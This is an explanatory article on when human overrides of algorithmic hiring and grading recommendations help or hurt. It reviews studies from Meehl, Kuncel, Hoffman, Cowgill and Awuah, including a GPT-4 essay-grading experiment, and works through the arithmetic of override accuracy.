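# Human override of algorithmic recommendations in hiring and grading: why full automation can beat human-AI assistance

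## How can a person and an algorithm share an evaluation?

Employers use algorithms to screen job applicants, and schools and examination bodies use them to mark written work. The algorithm usually produces a score, a rank or a piece of advice (a *recommendation*), and a person then makes the decision and may override it. Whether this human check helps depends on how the person and the algorithm divide the work and what information each has.

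*Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) compared three ways of evaluating applicants at an organisation that recruits teachers in Ghana. Each applicant writes six short essays, each scored from 1 to 5, and needs a total of at least 18 to get an interview. An evaluator might give an applicant 17 where an algorithm gives 20. In the *human-only* arrangement, the evaluator's 17 stands and the applicant is rejected. In the *assisted* arrangement, the evaluator sees the algorithm's 20 after reaching her own score. She can then keep her 17, move part of the way, or adopt the 20, and her choice is final. In the *automated* arrangement, the algorithm's score decides and the applicant gets an interview.

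In a fourth arrangement, *delegation*, a rule sends each case either to the algorithm or to a person. For example, totals far from 18 might go through on the algorithm's score alone, while an evaluator reads the close ones. Texas marks the written answers in its school tests roughly this way, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). A scoring engine marks every English-language answer and estimates how likely a human scorer would be to give the same mark. Answers with low estimates, called low-confidence answers, often sit on the border between two marks. They go to trained scorers, as do unusual answers, such as those that are very short, mostly copied or off the topic. At least a quarter of all answers reach a person, partly as a running check on the engine, and the person's mark then stands. How well delegation works depends on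 the routing rule. The agency's later report, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that the engine performed badly on low-confidence answers, so the rule was at least picking out hard cases.

In hiring, algorithms usually assist people rather than replace them. Dell'Acqua observes in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that firms are often reluctant to automate hiring entirely and want people who stay alert enough to overrule the algorithm when they have good reason. In some places the law also requires human review. Algorithms are mostly used early in the process, to sort applicants for a first interview. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, coded 40 works on recruitment systems and found none that established that the final employment decision could be safely automated. "Full automation" in this field therefore nearly always means automating one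 stage.

### What the algorithms take in and put out

A scored job test collects new facts about the applicant. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied one at 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service work. Applicants complete a long online questionnaire about technical skills, personality, cognitive ability and situations they might face on the job. The test's vendor has correlated earlier applicants' answers with their later job performance, and uses a formula based on those correlations to rate new applicants green for high potential, yellow for moderate or red for low. About 48% of applicants were rated green, 32% yellow and 20% red.

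Other algorithms learn from an employer's past decisions. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a résumé model for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a Fortune 500 firm. It uses an applicant's details to estimate the chance that they would receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The estimate is as much a prediction about the firm's interviewers as about the applicant. The Texas engine similarly learned from answers that human scorers had marked, and it is designed to reproduce the mark they would give.

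A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, doesn't need such a record. The employer gives it a rubric and an essay, and it returns a grade, with a written reason if the employer wants one. Awuah and colleagues, who used the LLM GPT-4, acknowledge that a model trained on past data might predict talent better, but such a model usually costs more to develop and requires expertise that most firms lack.

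These differences affect what an evaluator can add. A job test gives a manager information that isn't in the résumé. An LLM with a rubric reads only what the evaluator reads, so if its scores are better, it must be weighing the material better.

### Overrides and their causes

An *override* is a final human decision that differs from the recommendation. The evaluator who keeps her score of 17 has overridden the recommended 20. If she moves from 17 to 18, she has made a *revision*, a change to her first judgement after seeing the recommendation. Some studies would still count this as an override because 18 is not 20, even though 18 is enough for the interview and the outcome for the applicant is the same. This makes override rates hard to compare across studies. Sometimes researchers cannot observe overrides and have to infer them. Hoffman and colleagues count an "exception" when a manager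 hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. Their data do not include job offers, so a green applicant who turned the job down looks the same as one whom the manager passed over.

The choice of arrangement can matter only in *disagreement cases*, where the person's own judgement and the algorithm's recommendation differ. If the person would interview an applicant and the algorithm recommends doing so, the applicant gets an interview under any arrangement. If they agree on nine applicants in ten, the arrangement can affect the outcome for only the remaining one.

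A good reason to override an algorithm is *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the evaluator has and the algorithm lacks. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the standard example, which comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. Records show that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should disregard the 90% rate when predicting whether he will go.

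Evaluators can also override or accept a score for bad reasons. *Algorithm aversion* means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Automation bias* means accepting an algorithm's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The same evaluator can make both errors in one afternoon. Suppose she rejects the 20 because she doubts that any machine can recognise a good teacher, although its scores have a better record than her own. An hour later, tired, she accepts a 4 without checking the essay, which plainly answers a different question from the one on the form. A promising applicant has lost an interview and a weak one may have gained one. These mistakes do not cancel out, even though her override rate of one in two looks moderate.

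### The trouble with measuring quality

The employer will not find out whether the 17 was a mistake, because the rejected applicant never teaches a lesson there. Economists call this the "selective labels" problem, in which outcomes exist only for the people who were selected. Everybody can see the error when an evaluator overrides a rejection and the new hire fails, but nobody can see it when an override turns away an excellent applicant. Evaluators can therefore go on rejecting excellent applicants for years without any feedback that might correct them.

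Li and colleagues address the problem in three ways. First, they compare the algorithm with recruiters among applicants who were interviewed. Second, they estimate the missing outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar résumés, which works only if recruiters were not selecting on something absent from the data. Third, they use the firm's random assignment of applicants to screeners, because lenient screeners pass some applicants whom strict ones would have rejected. Each method relies on a different assumption, so agreement among the three is stronger evidence than any one result alone.

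Most studies instead use a substitute measure. One is a later interview, which gives a fresh opinion if the assessors have not seen the earlier scores. But it is still an opinion, and it covers only people who passed the screen and turned up. Job tenure is less subjective. Hoffman and colleagues use it because turnover was expensive at the firms they studied, where workers received weeks of paid training and the median worker stayed just 99 days. But tenure doesn't measure how well people work. Among hired workers who had since left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, hardly differed by colour.

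Another method, used in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, is to follow applicants into the wider labour market. This provides outcomes for rejected applicants too, but it treats other employers' choices as the test of merit. The Danish job portal Jobindex does not learn whether the candidates its recruiters contact are hired, so the measure there is how candidates respond to the suggested job. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that 71% of about 1.35 million contacted candidates never replied.

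Grading has no later event to check a score against. An essay often has no true mark beyond what other markers think of it, so the usual test is agreement between markers. Texas requires its engine to agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another. An engine could pass that test by repeating the scorers' shared mistakes, or fail it because it marked better than they do. Remarking doesn't establish the right score either. When the Dallas school district requested new scores for thousands of tests, about a third went up, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. But the district chose which tests to send, and a second marker often differs from the first whether or not a machine has been involved.

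Examination boards in England come closest to having known correct marks. They include "seed" answers, which senior examiners have already marked, in the work each examiner marks, and compare the two marks. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used 16.4 million marking records, nearly all from seeds, to estimate the chance that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the one the senior examiners' marks would yield. The chance ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature, although the chance of receiving a grade within one of the definitive grade was above 0.95 in every qualification. Seeds are an imperfect standard because the boards record a single correct mark even where several would be defensible, senior examiners can be wrong, and a board that chose easy seeds would make its marking look better than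 it is.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with formulas long before LLMs were used to read cover letters. Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) framed the comparison. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as combining data by informal human judgement, sometimes after discussion, and the mechanical method as combining them by a formal procedure such as an equation. A hiring manager who judges applicants informally is using the clinical method. Meehl asked which method predicts better when both use the same data and there are few possible outcomes, and he found that statistical rules were seldom worse and often much better.

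The earliest study he found dates from 1928. According to Recht, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 21 facts about each man before the Illinois parole board as 0 or 1 and added them up. Of the men this sum marked as safe, 86% kept their parole, compared with 85% and 80% of those whom two prison psychiatrists thought safe. For men marked as likely violators, the sum was right 51% of the time and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. The margins were narrow in places, but the sum classified every man, while the psychiatrists could reply "uncertain". Much later, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average.

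Recht argues that this result was close to inevitable, given how the contest keeps score. Put everyone with identical data into one group, and let q be the share of the group who succeed. If a forecaster makes prediction p for all of them, the group's average score is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0),

where S(p, 1) is the score that p earns when a person succeeds and S(p, 0) the score when a person fails. The best p depends on q and the scoring rule, and on nothing else. Say that 70 of 100 such applicants do well. Predicting success for all 100 is right 70 times. An evaluator who tries to pick out the 30 failures, with no information beyond the shared data, will on average be right about only 58 (49 of the successes and 9 of the failures). She can beat 70 only if she has seen a broken leg. The argument does assume that past rates still hold, and Recht notes that statistical rules go stale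 and need constant upkeep. It also takes the average as the sole standard, which the individual applicant may not accept.

The central evidence for hiring and education is a meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013). It covers 25 samples from 17 studies in which a formula and human experts each combined much the same information about the same kind of candidate. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The last column is a stricter estimate of how well the formula would predict outcomes for new candidates, since a formula is most accurate for the group used to set its weights.

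| Outcome | Samples | Judgement | Formula | Formula, stricter estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap for job performance is large and remains under the stricter estimate. It disappears for advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades, though experts never predict better than the formula. The training figures come from only 188 people. The result is hard to explain away because the experts knew the jobs and organisations, and in many cases had more information than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that experts weigh the same facts differently from one candidate to the next, and that these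 variations rarely add enough insight to make up for the noise. Earlier research found that a formula fitted to an expert's own past judgements predicts better than the expert does.

All of this compares human judgement alone with automation. It does not measure how well experts decide after seeing the formula's answer, as most evaluators now do. Kuncel and colleagues suggested studying an approach in which experts start from the formula's score, make limited adjustments and record their reasons. They cite a 1987 survey of people who carried out individual assessments, in which 2% relied on purely mechanical methods and close to half combined statistics with judgement. They wrote that it was unknown how well those combinations worked.

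## When does overriding an algorithm improve a decision?

A person who has seen an algorithm's recommendation can improve on it only where she changes it. If she accepts it, the final decision is the one the algorithm would have produced alone, and her review has neither helped nor harmed. So the whole difference between the assisted and the automated arrangement comes from overrides:

value of assisted − value of automated = share of cases overridden × average gain per override

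Value here means whatever the employer or school wants from its decisions, such as correct marks or months of tenure, averaged over all cases. The gain from an override is the value of the person's decision minus the value of the recommendation it replaced. If managers override a tenth of recommendations, and overrides shorten the new worker's stay by an average of 20 days, average tenure across all hires falls by two days.

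The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever the reviewer's reasons were. It leaves out the cost of her time, so overrides must do somewhat better than break even to justify paying for review. It also treats each case separately, but when an employer has a fixed number of vacancies, hiring one applicant means rejecting another, and the gain from an override is the difference between the two. A partial override that doesn't change the outcome, such as an 18 instead of the recommended 20, has no gain.

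### How often an override has to be right

In a yes/no decision, every override either fixes an error or creates one. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 cases and a reviewer overrides 20 of its recommendations. Seven of her overrides fix errors, and the other 13 replace a right decision with a wrong one. That leaves 80 + 7 − 13 = 74 right decisions. In the equation, the override rate is 0.20 and the average gain per override is (7 − 13)/20 = −0.30, so accuracy changes by 0.20 × (−0.30) = −0.06.

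This reviewer has some skill. The algorithm errs in 20% of cases, so if she had picked her 20 cases at random, about four would have been errors and accuracy would have dropped to 68%. Instead, 35% of the cases she picked were errors. That still wasn't enough to improve accuracy, because most of the recommendations she had to choose from were already right.

Let h be the share of overrides that hit a real error. Each hit adds a right decision and each miss removes one, so

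change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (2h − 1).

This is positive only when h is above one half. A reviewer with no skill at all has an h equal to the algorithm's error rate, so the better the algorithm, the further above chance she has to be:

| Algorithm's accuracy | Share of random overrides that would fix an error | Multiple of the chance rate at which overrides break even |
|---|---|---|
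| 60% | 40% | 1.25 |
| 80% | 20% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10% | 5 |
| 95% | 5% | 10 |
| 99% | 1% | 50 |

The same reviewer can therefore improve one algorithm's decisions and worsen another's. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of an algorithm's errors and wrongly rejects only 5% of its correct recommendations, which most employers would consider excellent. Over 2,000 cases, an algorithm with 80% accuracy makes 400 errors. She fixes 320 of them and wrongly rejects 80 of the 1,600 correct recommendations, so accuracy rises to 92%. An algorithm with 95% accuracy makes only 100 errors. She fixes 80 of them but wrongly rejects 95 of the 1,900 correct recommendations, so accuracy falls to 94.25%. She is equally skilled in both cases, but with the more accurate algorithm there are fewer errors for her to fix and more correct recommendations for her to reject by mistake.

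A reviewer can be useful without being more accurate than the algorithm. If the reviewer in the first example overrides every time she disagrees, the final decisions are the ones she would have made alone, and accuracy is 74%. But suppose she is sure of herself in only six of the 20 disagreement cases, and is right in four of those. If she overrides only those six, accuracy is 80 + 4 − 2 = 82%, which is better than she or the algorithm would do alone. To do this, she needs some sense of which of her disagreements rest on a broken leg and which are just a different opinion. Much of the hope for human review depends on evaluators having that sense, and this arithmetic doesn't show whether they do.

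### When one error costs more than the other

So far a wrong yes and a wrong no have counted the same. In screening they rarely do. Interviewing someone who turns out to be unsuitable wastes an afternoon, while turning away someone excellent may cost the employer years of good work. Write W for the cost of a wasted interview and M for the cost of a missed good applicant. Overriding a rejection pays when

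h > W / (W + M),

and overriding a recommendation to interview pays when

h > M / (W + M).

If missing a good applicant is as bad as wasting an interview, an override in either direction helps when the reviewer is right more than half the time. If missing a good applicant is as bad as wasting nine interviews, interviewing a rejected applicant helps when that applicant has more than a 10% chance of being good, and turning away a recommended one helps only if the reviewer is right more than 90% of the time.

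This can change whether the reviewer whose overrides cut accuracy to 74% helped her employer. If all 20 of her overrides gave interviews to applicants the algorithm had rejected, the seven good applicants are worth 63 wasted interviews and the other 13 wasted one interview each, so she left the employer 50 interviews better off while lowering accuracy. If she instead turned away 20 recommended applicants, she saved seven interviews but lost 13 good applicants, a net loss equivalent to 110 interviews. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so an employer that wants to know whether its reviewers help has to look at the direction of their overrides as well as how often they are right.

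If rejecting a good candidate is worse than interviewing a weak one, the designer can account for this by setting a low cut-off, so that the algorithm recommends anyone with more than a 10% chance of succeeding. The people it still rejects are then not worth interviewing on the recorded facts, and a reviewer can improve on those rejections only by knowing something that isn't in the record. If the designer instead set the cut-off as though both errors were equally bad, a reviewer with no private information can improve on the algorithm by favouring interviews, though lowering the cut-off would achieve the same result for less money.

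### Managers who hired against a job test

To apply these rules, an employer has to know h, but it can't observe h directly because of the selective labels problem. Hoffman and colleagues worked around this problem by comparing managers who often hired against the job test's recommendations with managers who seldom did.

Their reasoning starts from a small model. A manager sees each applicant's test colour and also forms her own impression from the interview and résumé. The impression is noisy, and the less noise it contains, the better her private information. She then ranks applicants by her best estimate of

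(1 − k) × a + k × b,

where a is the applicant's worth to the firm, b is anything else that attracts her, and k, which lies between 0 and 1, is her bias. The b might be a shared hobby or a preference for people from a certain background. It might also be plain overconfidence in her reading of an interview, so "bias" in this model covers honest mistakes as well as prejudice.

Good private information and bias both lead a manager to depart from the test more often, but information improves her hires while bias makes them worse. An unbiased manager departs from the test only when she knows something that justifies it. If she makes more exceptions than a colleague, she must be better informed, and her hires should be better. So if the managers who make more exceptions end up with worse hires, some of those exceptions must come from bias or error. This comparison is useful because it doesn't require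 outcomes for rejected applicants.

Worse hires among managers who often override the hiring test show that bias is present, but not whether it is large enough for the firm to gain from removing their discretion. A biased manager can still know enough to choose better than the test alone. In the model, removing a manager's discretion helps the firm only when her bias exceeds a limit that depends on how much private information she has.

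The data cover 127 locations, 97 of which adopted the test during the period, and nearly 266,000 hires. The work resembled data entry, call handling or the marking of standardised tests, and each worker did it alone. Once the test was in place, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from a pool of some 403,000 applicants. The managers saw each applicant's colour rating but not the answers behind it. Firms encouraged them to consider the rating, and some had policies against hiring low scorers, but managers kept a good deal of leeway.

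Firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare new workers at locations with the test to those at locations still without it, allowing for lasting differences between places. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer, according to an estimate that accounts for the many workers who had not yet left when the data ended. On completed jobs alone the gain was about 14%, and NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a summary of an earlier draft, gives about 15%. The share of new workers who stayed at least a year rose by 7.5 percentage points. Managers with the test clearly did better than managers without it, but they might still have lost some of the test's potential benefit.

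To measure how much managers overrode the ratings, Hoffman and colleagues grouped applicants into pools, each containing everyone one manager could consider at one location in one month. For each hired applicant, they counted the better-rated applicants in the pool who were not hired. They then added up these counts and divided the sum by the largest possible for that pool, given its applicants' colour ratings and the number of hires.

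Suppose a manager needs three workers from a pool of five green applicants, three yellow and two red. She hires two greens and a yellow. Three greens remain unhired, so the yellow counts as three exceptions. She would have made the most exceptions by hiring both reds and one yellow. Each red would have counted as seven (five greens and two yellows left out) and the yellow as five, for a total of 19. Her exception rate is therefore 3/19, or about 16%. If her third hire had been a red instead of a yellow, it would have been 6/19, or about 32%. Dividing by the maximum is meant to keep a manager from seeming prone to overriding the algorithm merely because few greens applied.

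The average exception rate across pools was 22%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across managers. Managers did take the test into account, since about 86% of hires came from pools with fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. With the full set of controls, the hires of a manager one standard deviation above the average in exceptions stayed about 6% less time than those of an average manager at the same location with similar applicant pools. That estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from almost nothing to just over 10%. The differences between locations were larger. The test lengthened tenure by about 25% at a location with an average exception rate. Assuming a linear relationship, the gain was about 10% at a location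 one standard deviation above the average and about 45% at a location one standard deviation below it.

Neither figure is the average gain per override. The study's closest estimate comes from comparing applicants within the same pool. Managers sometimes passed over a higher-rated applicant one month and hired that person later, so their tenure can be compared with that of the person hired first. Greens hired later stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired before them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the manager had first hired a red, greens hired later stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows about 12% longer. On this evidence, choosing a yellow over a green made little or no difference to tenure, and choosing a red was usually a mistake. The comparison leaves out passed-over applicants who were never hired, and they may have been different.

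Managers who made more exceptions do not seem to have accepted shorter tenure in return for faster work. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour, meaning calls handled, items entered or tests marked, for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms. A manager one standard deviation higher in exceptions hired people who completed 0.11 fewer tasks an hour, where the average was a little over eight. That is no real difference, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny gain in speed. Neither tenure nor output per hour would capture some qualities that a manager might care about, such as courtesy on the telephone.

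Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, not only because they know more. That seems right for these firms, with some reservations about how strongly the data support it.

The study did not randomly assign managers to make many or few exceptions. The main worry is that data on job offers are missing, so some exceptions may not have been the manager's choice. The result holds in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely to happen, and comparing managers within a location removes the effect of working at an unattractive site. The result is more sensitive to how exceptions are counted. When the researchers instead gave each hire points for its colour, managers one standard deviation higher on the exception measure had hires whose tenure was about 1% to 7% shorter, depending on the version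 of the measure and the controls. In some versions, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

The choice of outcome also favours the test, because its vendor built it largely to predict who would leave and the study judged recruiters by who left. Recruiters often had other targets, above all filling a set number of places by a set date. A recruiter who needs 20 people by the first of March may be doing what her employer wants when she hires an applicant whom the test rated red but who can start at once.

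These workers did one simple task without a team, and Hoffman and colleagues expect private information to count for more in complex work. They cite evidence that managers' discretion has value in a highly skilled service profession. The recruiters also rarely supervised the people they hired, so the recruiters had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The firms had chosen to buy the test, presumably because they expected it to help.

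In Analysis Group's 2026 interview *The Hiring Revolution*, Hoffman notes that the link between frequent overrides and shorter tenure "was not uniform across all managers" and says that it does not mean algorithms should replace human decisions entirely. This is consistent with the identity, since some managers' gains may be well above zero even when the average is below it. A firm would want to keep those managers' overrides and restrict the others', but it is hard to identify them from ordinary personnel records because a manager who hires a few dozen people a year can look good or bad by luck.

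### Interviewing the people whom screeners rejected

Researchers can test more directly whether overrides improve decisions by carrying out the recommendations that people would have overridden and observing the results. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, did this at a large company hiring software engineers.

The company had trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive a job offer. It used only the text of the résumé, which the human screeners could read too. Over roughly a year it scored about 40,000 applications and flagged about 800 that had at least a 10% chance of ending in an offer. A computer picked half of the flagged applicants at random and guaranteed them an interview. The other half went to the screeners as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment, and the records made it look as if a screener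 had chosen every interviewee.

The difficulty is that nobody can point to the guaranteed applicants whom a screener would have turned down. Cowgill recovers their results from the difference between the two halves:

success rate of applicants only the algorithm wanted = (difference in offers) / (difference in interviews),

with both differences measured per applicant. About 50% of the flagged applicants in the ordinary half got an interview. The guarantee added another 30 percentage points, and most of the remainder had withdrawn, usually to take another job. To see the calculation in round numbers, put 400 applicants in each half. The guarantee produces 120 extra interviews. If it also produces 44 extra offers, the applicants whom the screeners would have rejected succeed 44/120 of the time, or about 37%. Everyone else in the two halves cancels out, because random assignment makes the halves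 alike. This isolates one type of disagreement case, the applicant whom the algorithm recommends and the screener would reject.

Cowgill reports the 37% figure. These applicants were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than the applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners approved. About 87% of those who received an offer accepted it, a higher rate than in the ordinary half. Once at work, they were also 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The measure was lines of code added and deleted, which is crude, although other programmers had to review the code before it counted.

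The screeners' rejections would have made hiring decisions worse, even though some 63% of the people they would have turned away failed to get an offer. The company treated a 10% chance of an offer as enough for an interview. If that cut-off reflects what it stood to gain and lose, missing a good engineer was as bad as wasting nine interviews, so a rejection had to be right at least 90% of the time. That ratio is rough, because the company set the cut-off partly by how many interviews its staff could fit in. Firmer evidence is that the people the screeners would have rejected did better than the applicants approved by both the algorithm and the screeners, whom the company already thought worth interviewing.

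Cowgill found that a simple formula using a few résumé variables could deliver between 70% and 90% of the algorithm's advantage. The screeners' problem was evidently mostly how they weighed the information they had, rather than a lack of information.

The result is much less informative about full automation, because the experiment only added interviews and never took one away from an applicant the screeners wanted. The flagged group supplied about 30% of the engineers the company hired from these applicants over the period. The other 70% or so had scored below the algorithm's cut-off but were picked out by the screeners, and an employer that handed the decision to the algorithm at that cut-off would have lost them. The employer could have lowered the cut-off, and the algorithm still did better than the screeners when Cowgill gave both the same number of interviews. But the experiment supports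 stopping screeners from vetoing the algorithm's choices much more strongly than it supports letting the algorithm veto theirs. The most helpful comparison would be with applicants whom only the screeners wanted, but the paper has a placeholder instead of that number. The draft dates from March 2020 and is unfinished, and Cowgill's CV does not list the paper among publications or papers under review (Cowgill, 2026).

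The experiment also offers some evidence on human-AI assistance. Before the guaranteed interviews, the company showed these applicants to screeners, told them that the algorithm had recommended an interview and asked whether they agreed. Excluding applicants who had withdrawn, they agreed in 85% of cases. Screeners who judged flagged applicants without knowing about the algorithm approved only 60%. So the recommendation alone, with no explanation or record of past performance, removed more than half of the disagreement. The screeners also rated each applicant from 1 to 5. Their ratings had some power to predict who would pass, but none once Cowgill took the algorithm's ranking into account. If that holds for the 15% whom they still wanted to reject, their remaining overrides would have been close to random, and the break-even table shows the effect of random overrides. The newer experiment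 in *A Brave New World of Hiring* also found that an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in the labour market substantially better than recruiters did.

Cowgill argues that an algorithm trained on screeners' past choices can do better than the screeners because people are inconsistent. A screener who generally avoids graduates of little-known colleges will sometimes let one through because of a good mood or a quiet morning, and another screener may let through several. These accidents serve as small experiments. If the graduates do well in their interviews, the algorithm learns the pattern and applies it every time. In Cowgill's model, screeners who are biased and perfectly consistent produce an algorithm with exactly their bias, because the data contain no accidents to learn from. If they are only slightly inconsistent, the algorithm can be worse than they are, since it removes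 the occasional lucky exception. It improves on them only when their decisions are inconsistent enough. Consistent with this account, the candidates who gained in the experiment tended to come from less prestigious colleges, to have no referral from an employee and to have little or no previous experience.

Other employers cannot count on the same thing happening. At the Fortune 500 firm that Li and colleagues studied, a standard algorithm trained on past decisions also raised the share of interviewed applicants who were hired, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the firm's recruiters did. Li and colleagues' remedy was an algorithm that deliberately supplies the missing experiments by giving extra credit to applicants from groups the firm knows little about. A recruiter who overrides a standard algorithm to interview such an applicant may lose a little on that interview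 but still leave the firm with better data for the next round. The override identity does not include that benefit because it adds up the gains case by case.

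## What happened when one employer tried all three arrangements?

Awuah and colleagues compared the human-only, assisted and automated arrangements using real applications, and followed the applicants until they took the job or dropped out. Neither Hoffman and colleagues nor Cowgill compared all three. The employer was Lead for Ghana, a non-profit that places recent graduates in poor rural schools for two years, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the plan the researchers filed in July 2023 as the experiment began.

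The fellowship is prestigious, and in a typical year 15–20% of applicants receive an offer. About 1,030 people applied in 2023. The researchers excluded ineligible applicants and those whose applications the staff had graded on another system, which left 697. Each had answered six questions, including why they wanted to be a fellow, what an excellent education is and how they had led other people. The evaluators, who were staff or former fellows, graded the answers with a rubric in which each higher grade adds a requirement. For the question about overcoming a challenge, a 3 requires a clear account of one challenge and how the applicant overcame it. A 4 requires more than one challenge, and a 5 also requires the applicant to explain what they would have done differently.

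The March 2023 version of GPT-4 graded the same essays. Its instructions included the rubric and some background on the organisation, but no graded essays. They also listed extra qualities to look for at each grade, such as "passion and enthusiasm", which GPT-4 had earlier drawn from examples. GPT-4 therefore had slightly more guidance than the rubric alone, but the evaluators had also been trained to apply the rubric.

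A person and GPT-4 both graded every application, and random assignment determined whose grades counted. The human-only arm had 194 applications, the assisted arm 328 and the automated arm 175. In the assisted arm, evaluators saw GPT-4's grade for each essay after entering their own, and for half of these applications they also saw a short rationale.

Applicants with a total of 18 or more could attend an assessment day, where they did a problem-solving exercise, a group activity, a mock lesson and an interview. The assessors had not graded the essays in the experiment and did not know which arm an applicant came from. The essay grades no longer counted, and applicants who averaged at least 50 out of 100 on the day received an offer.

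### Offers and hires

Awuah and colleagues report the percentages below, and the counts follow from them.

| | Human-only | Assisted | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 194 | 328 | 175 |
| Reached the cut-off | 115 (59.3%) | 217 (66.2%) | 162 (92.6%) |
| Attended the assessment day | 55 (28.4%) | 108 (32.9%) | 84 (48.0%) |
| Received an offer | 40 (20.6%) | 83 (25.3%) | 68 (38.9%) |
| Accepted the offer | 29 (14.9%) | 54 (16.5%) | 46 (26.3%) |

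With controls for differences between evaluators and a few facts about the applicants, automation raised the share of applicants who received an offer by 17.4 percentage points over the human-only arm, an increase of 84%. It raised the share hired by 10.9 points, or 73%. The hiring estimate is rough, and the data are consistent with a gain of about 2 to 19 points.

Assistance raised offers by 4.9 points and hires by 1.9, but either difference could easily be due to chance. The data fit anything from a 5-point loss in hires to an 8-point gain, so the experiment doesn't prove that assistance was useless. Automation did clearly better than assistance on both measures.

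An undated abstract of the study, listed under Awuah's name, reports the same 73% improvement and concludes that the results favour "fully automated deployment" of generative AI for this task. Whether the results support that conclusion depends on where the extra hires came from.

### More invitations or better choices?

GPT-4 gave higher grades than the human evaluators, averaging 3.7 per essay, while the evaluators' first grades averaged 3.0. Over six essays, that comes to about 22 points from GPT-4 and 18 from an evaluator, which was exactly the cut-off. A typical applicant therefore passed comfortably when graded by GPT-4 and was borderline when graded by a human.

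An employer that invites more people will usually make more offers, even if it picks them at random. To separate the number of invitations from the quality of the choices, write

offers per applicant = share invited × offers per person invited.

For the human-only arm this is 0.593 × 0.348 = 0.206, for the assisted arm 0.662 × 0.382 = 0.253, and for the automated arm 0.926 × 0.420 = 0.389. The second factor in each product is the share of invited people who received an offer, which was about 35% when evaluators chose on their own, 38% with assistance, and 42% under automation.

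Most of the automated arm's 18-point lead in offers came from inviting more applicants. If it had still invited 92.6% of its applicants but only 34.8% of them had succeeded, as in the human-only arm, 32% of its applicants would have received offers. By this calculation, nearly 12 points of the gap came from inviting more people and under 7 from a higher success rate among them. If the success rate is changed first and the number of invitations second, invitations account for 14 points. The difference in success rates is also uncertain. With so few invitations, the data are consistent with anything from a 4-point disadvantage for automation to a 19-point advantage.

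If Lead for Ghana had ignored the essays and invited all 175 applicants in the automated arm, the 68 who received offers would presumably still have received them, and some of the 13 whom GPT-4 rejected might have too. Dropping the screen would therefore have produced at least as many offers per applicant as automating it. The headline comparison can't show that GPT-4 is good at picking teachers, because GPT-4 rejected so few applicants.

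Allowing for chance, the evaluators working without assistance screened applicants about as well as a lottery would have. A useful screen should select people who succeed more often than applicants in general. In the automated arm, at least 39% of all applicants were good enough to receive an offer and available to attend, and random assignment makes the arms alike on average. Yet only 35% of the people the evaluators chose on their own received an offer. The evaluators may have taken less care than usual because they knew that some of their unassisted grades would not count.

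The lenient grading that produced the extra invitations was specific to this model. Awuah and colleagues later had three other LLMs grade the same essays. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both averaged about 3.5, but Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 3.07, or a little over 18 points per application. With Gemini and the same cut-off, the pass rate would probably have been much closer to the evaluators', and most of the gain from volume would have disappeared. An employer that buys a screening model and keeps its old cut-off may unintentionally change how many people it interviews.

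### The highest-ranked applicants

A fairer test of judgement compares equal numbers of applicants from each arm, as the researchers had planned to do. In their AEA RCT Registry entry, the main measure of how well the arms selected is the quality of the top-ranked candidates, with the same number taken from each arm. The entry doesn't list offers or hires at a fixed cut-off. The paper's comparison is close to the registered one, except that it uses offers instead of scores from the assessment day.

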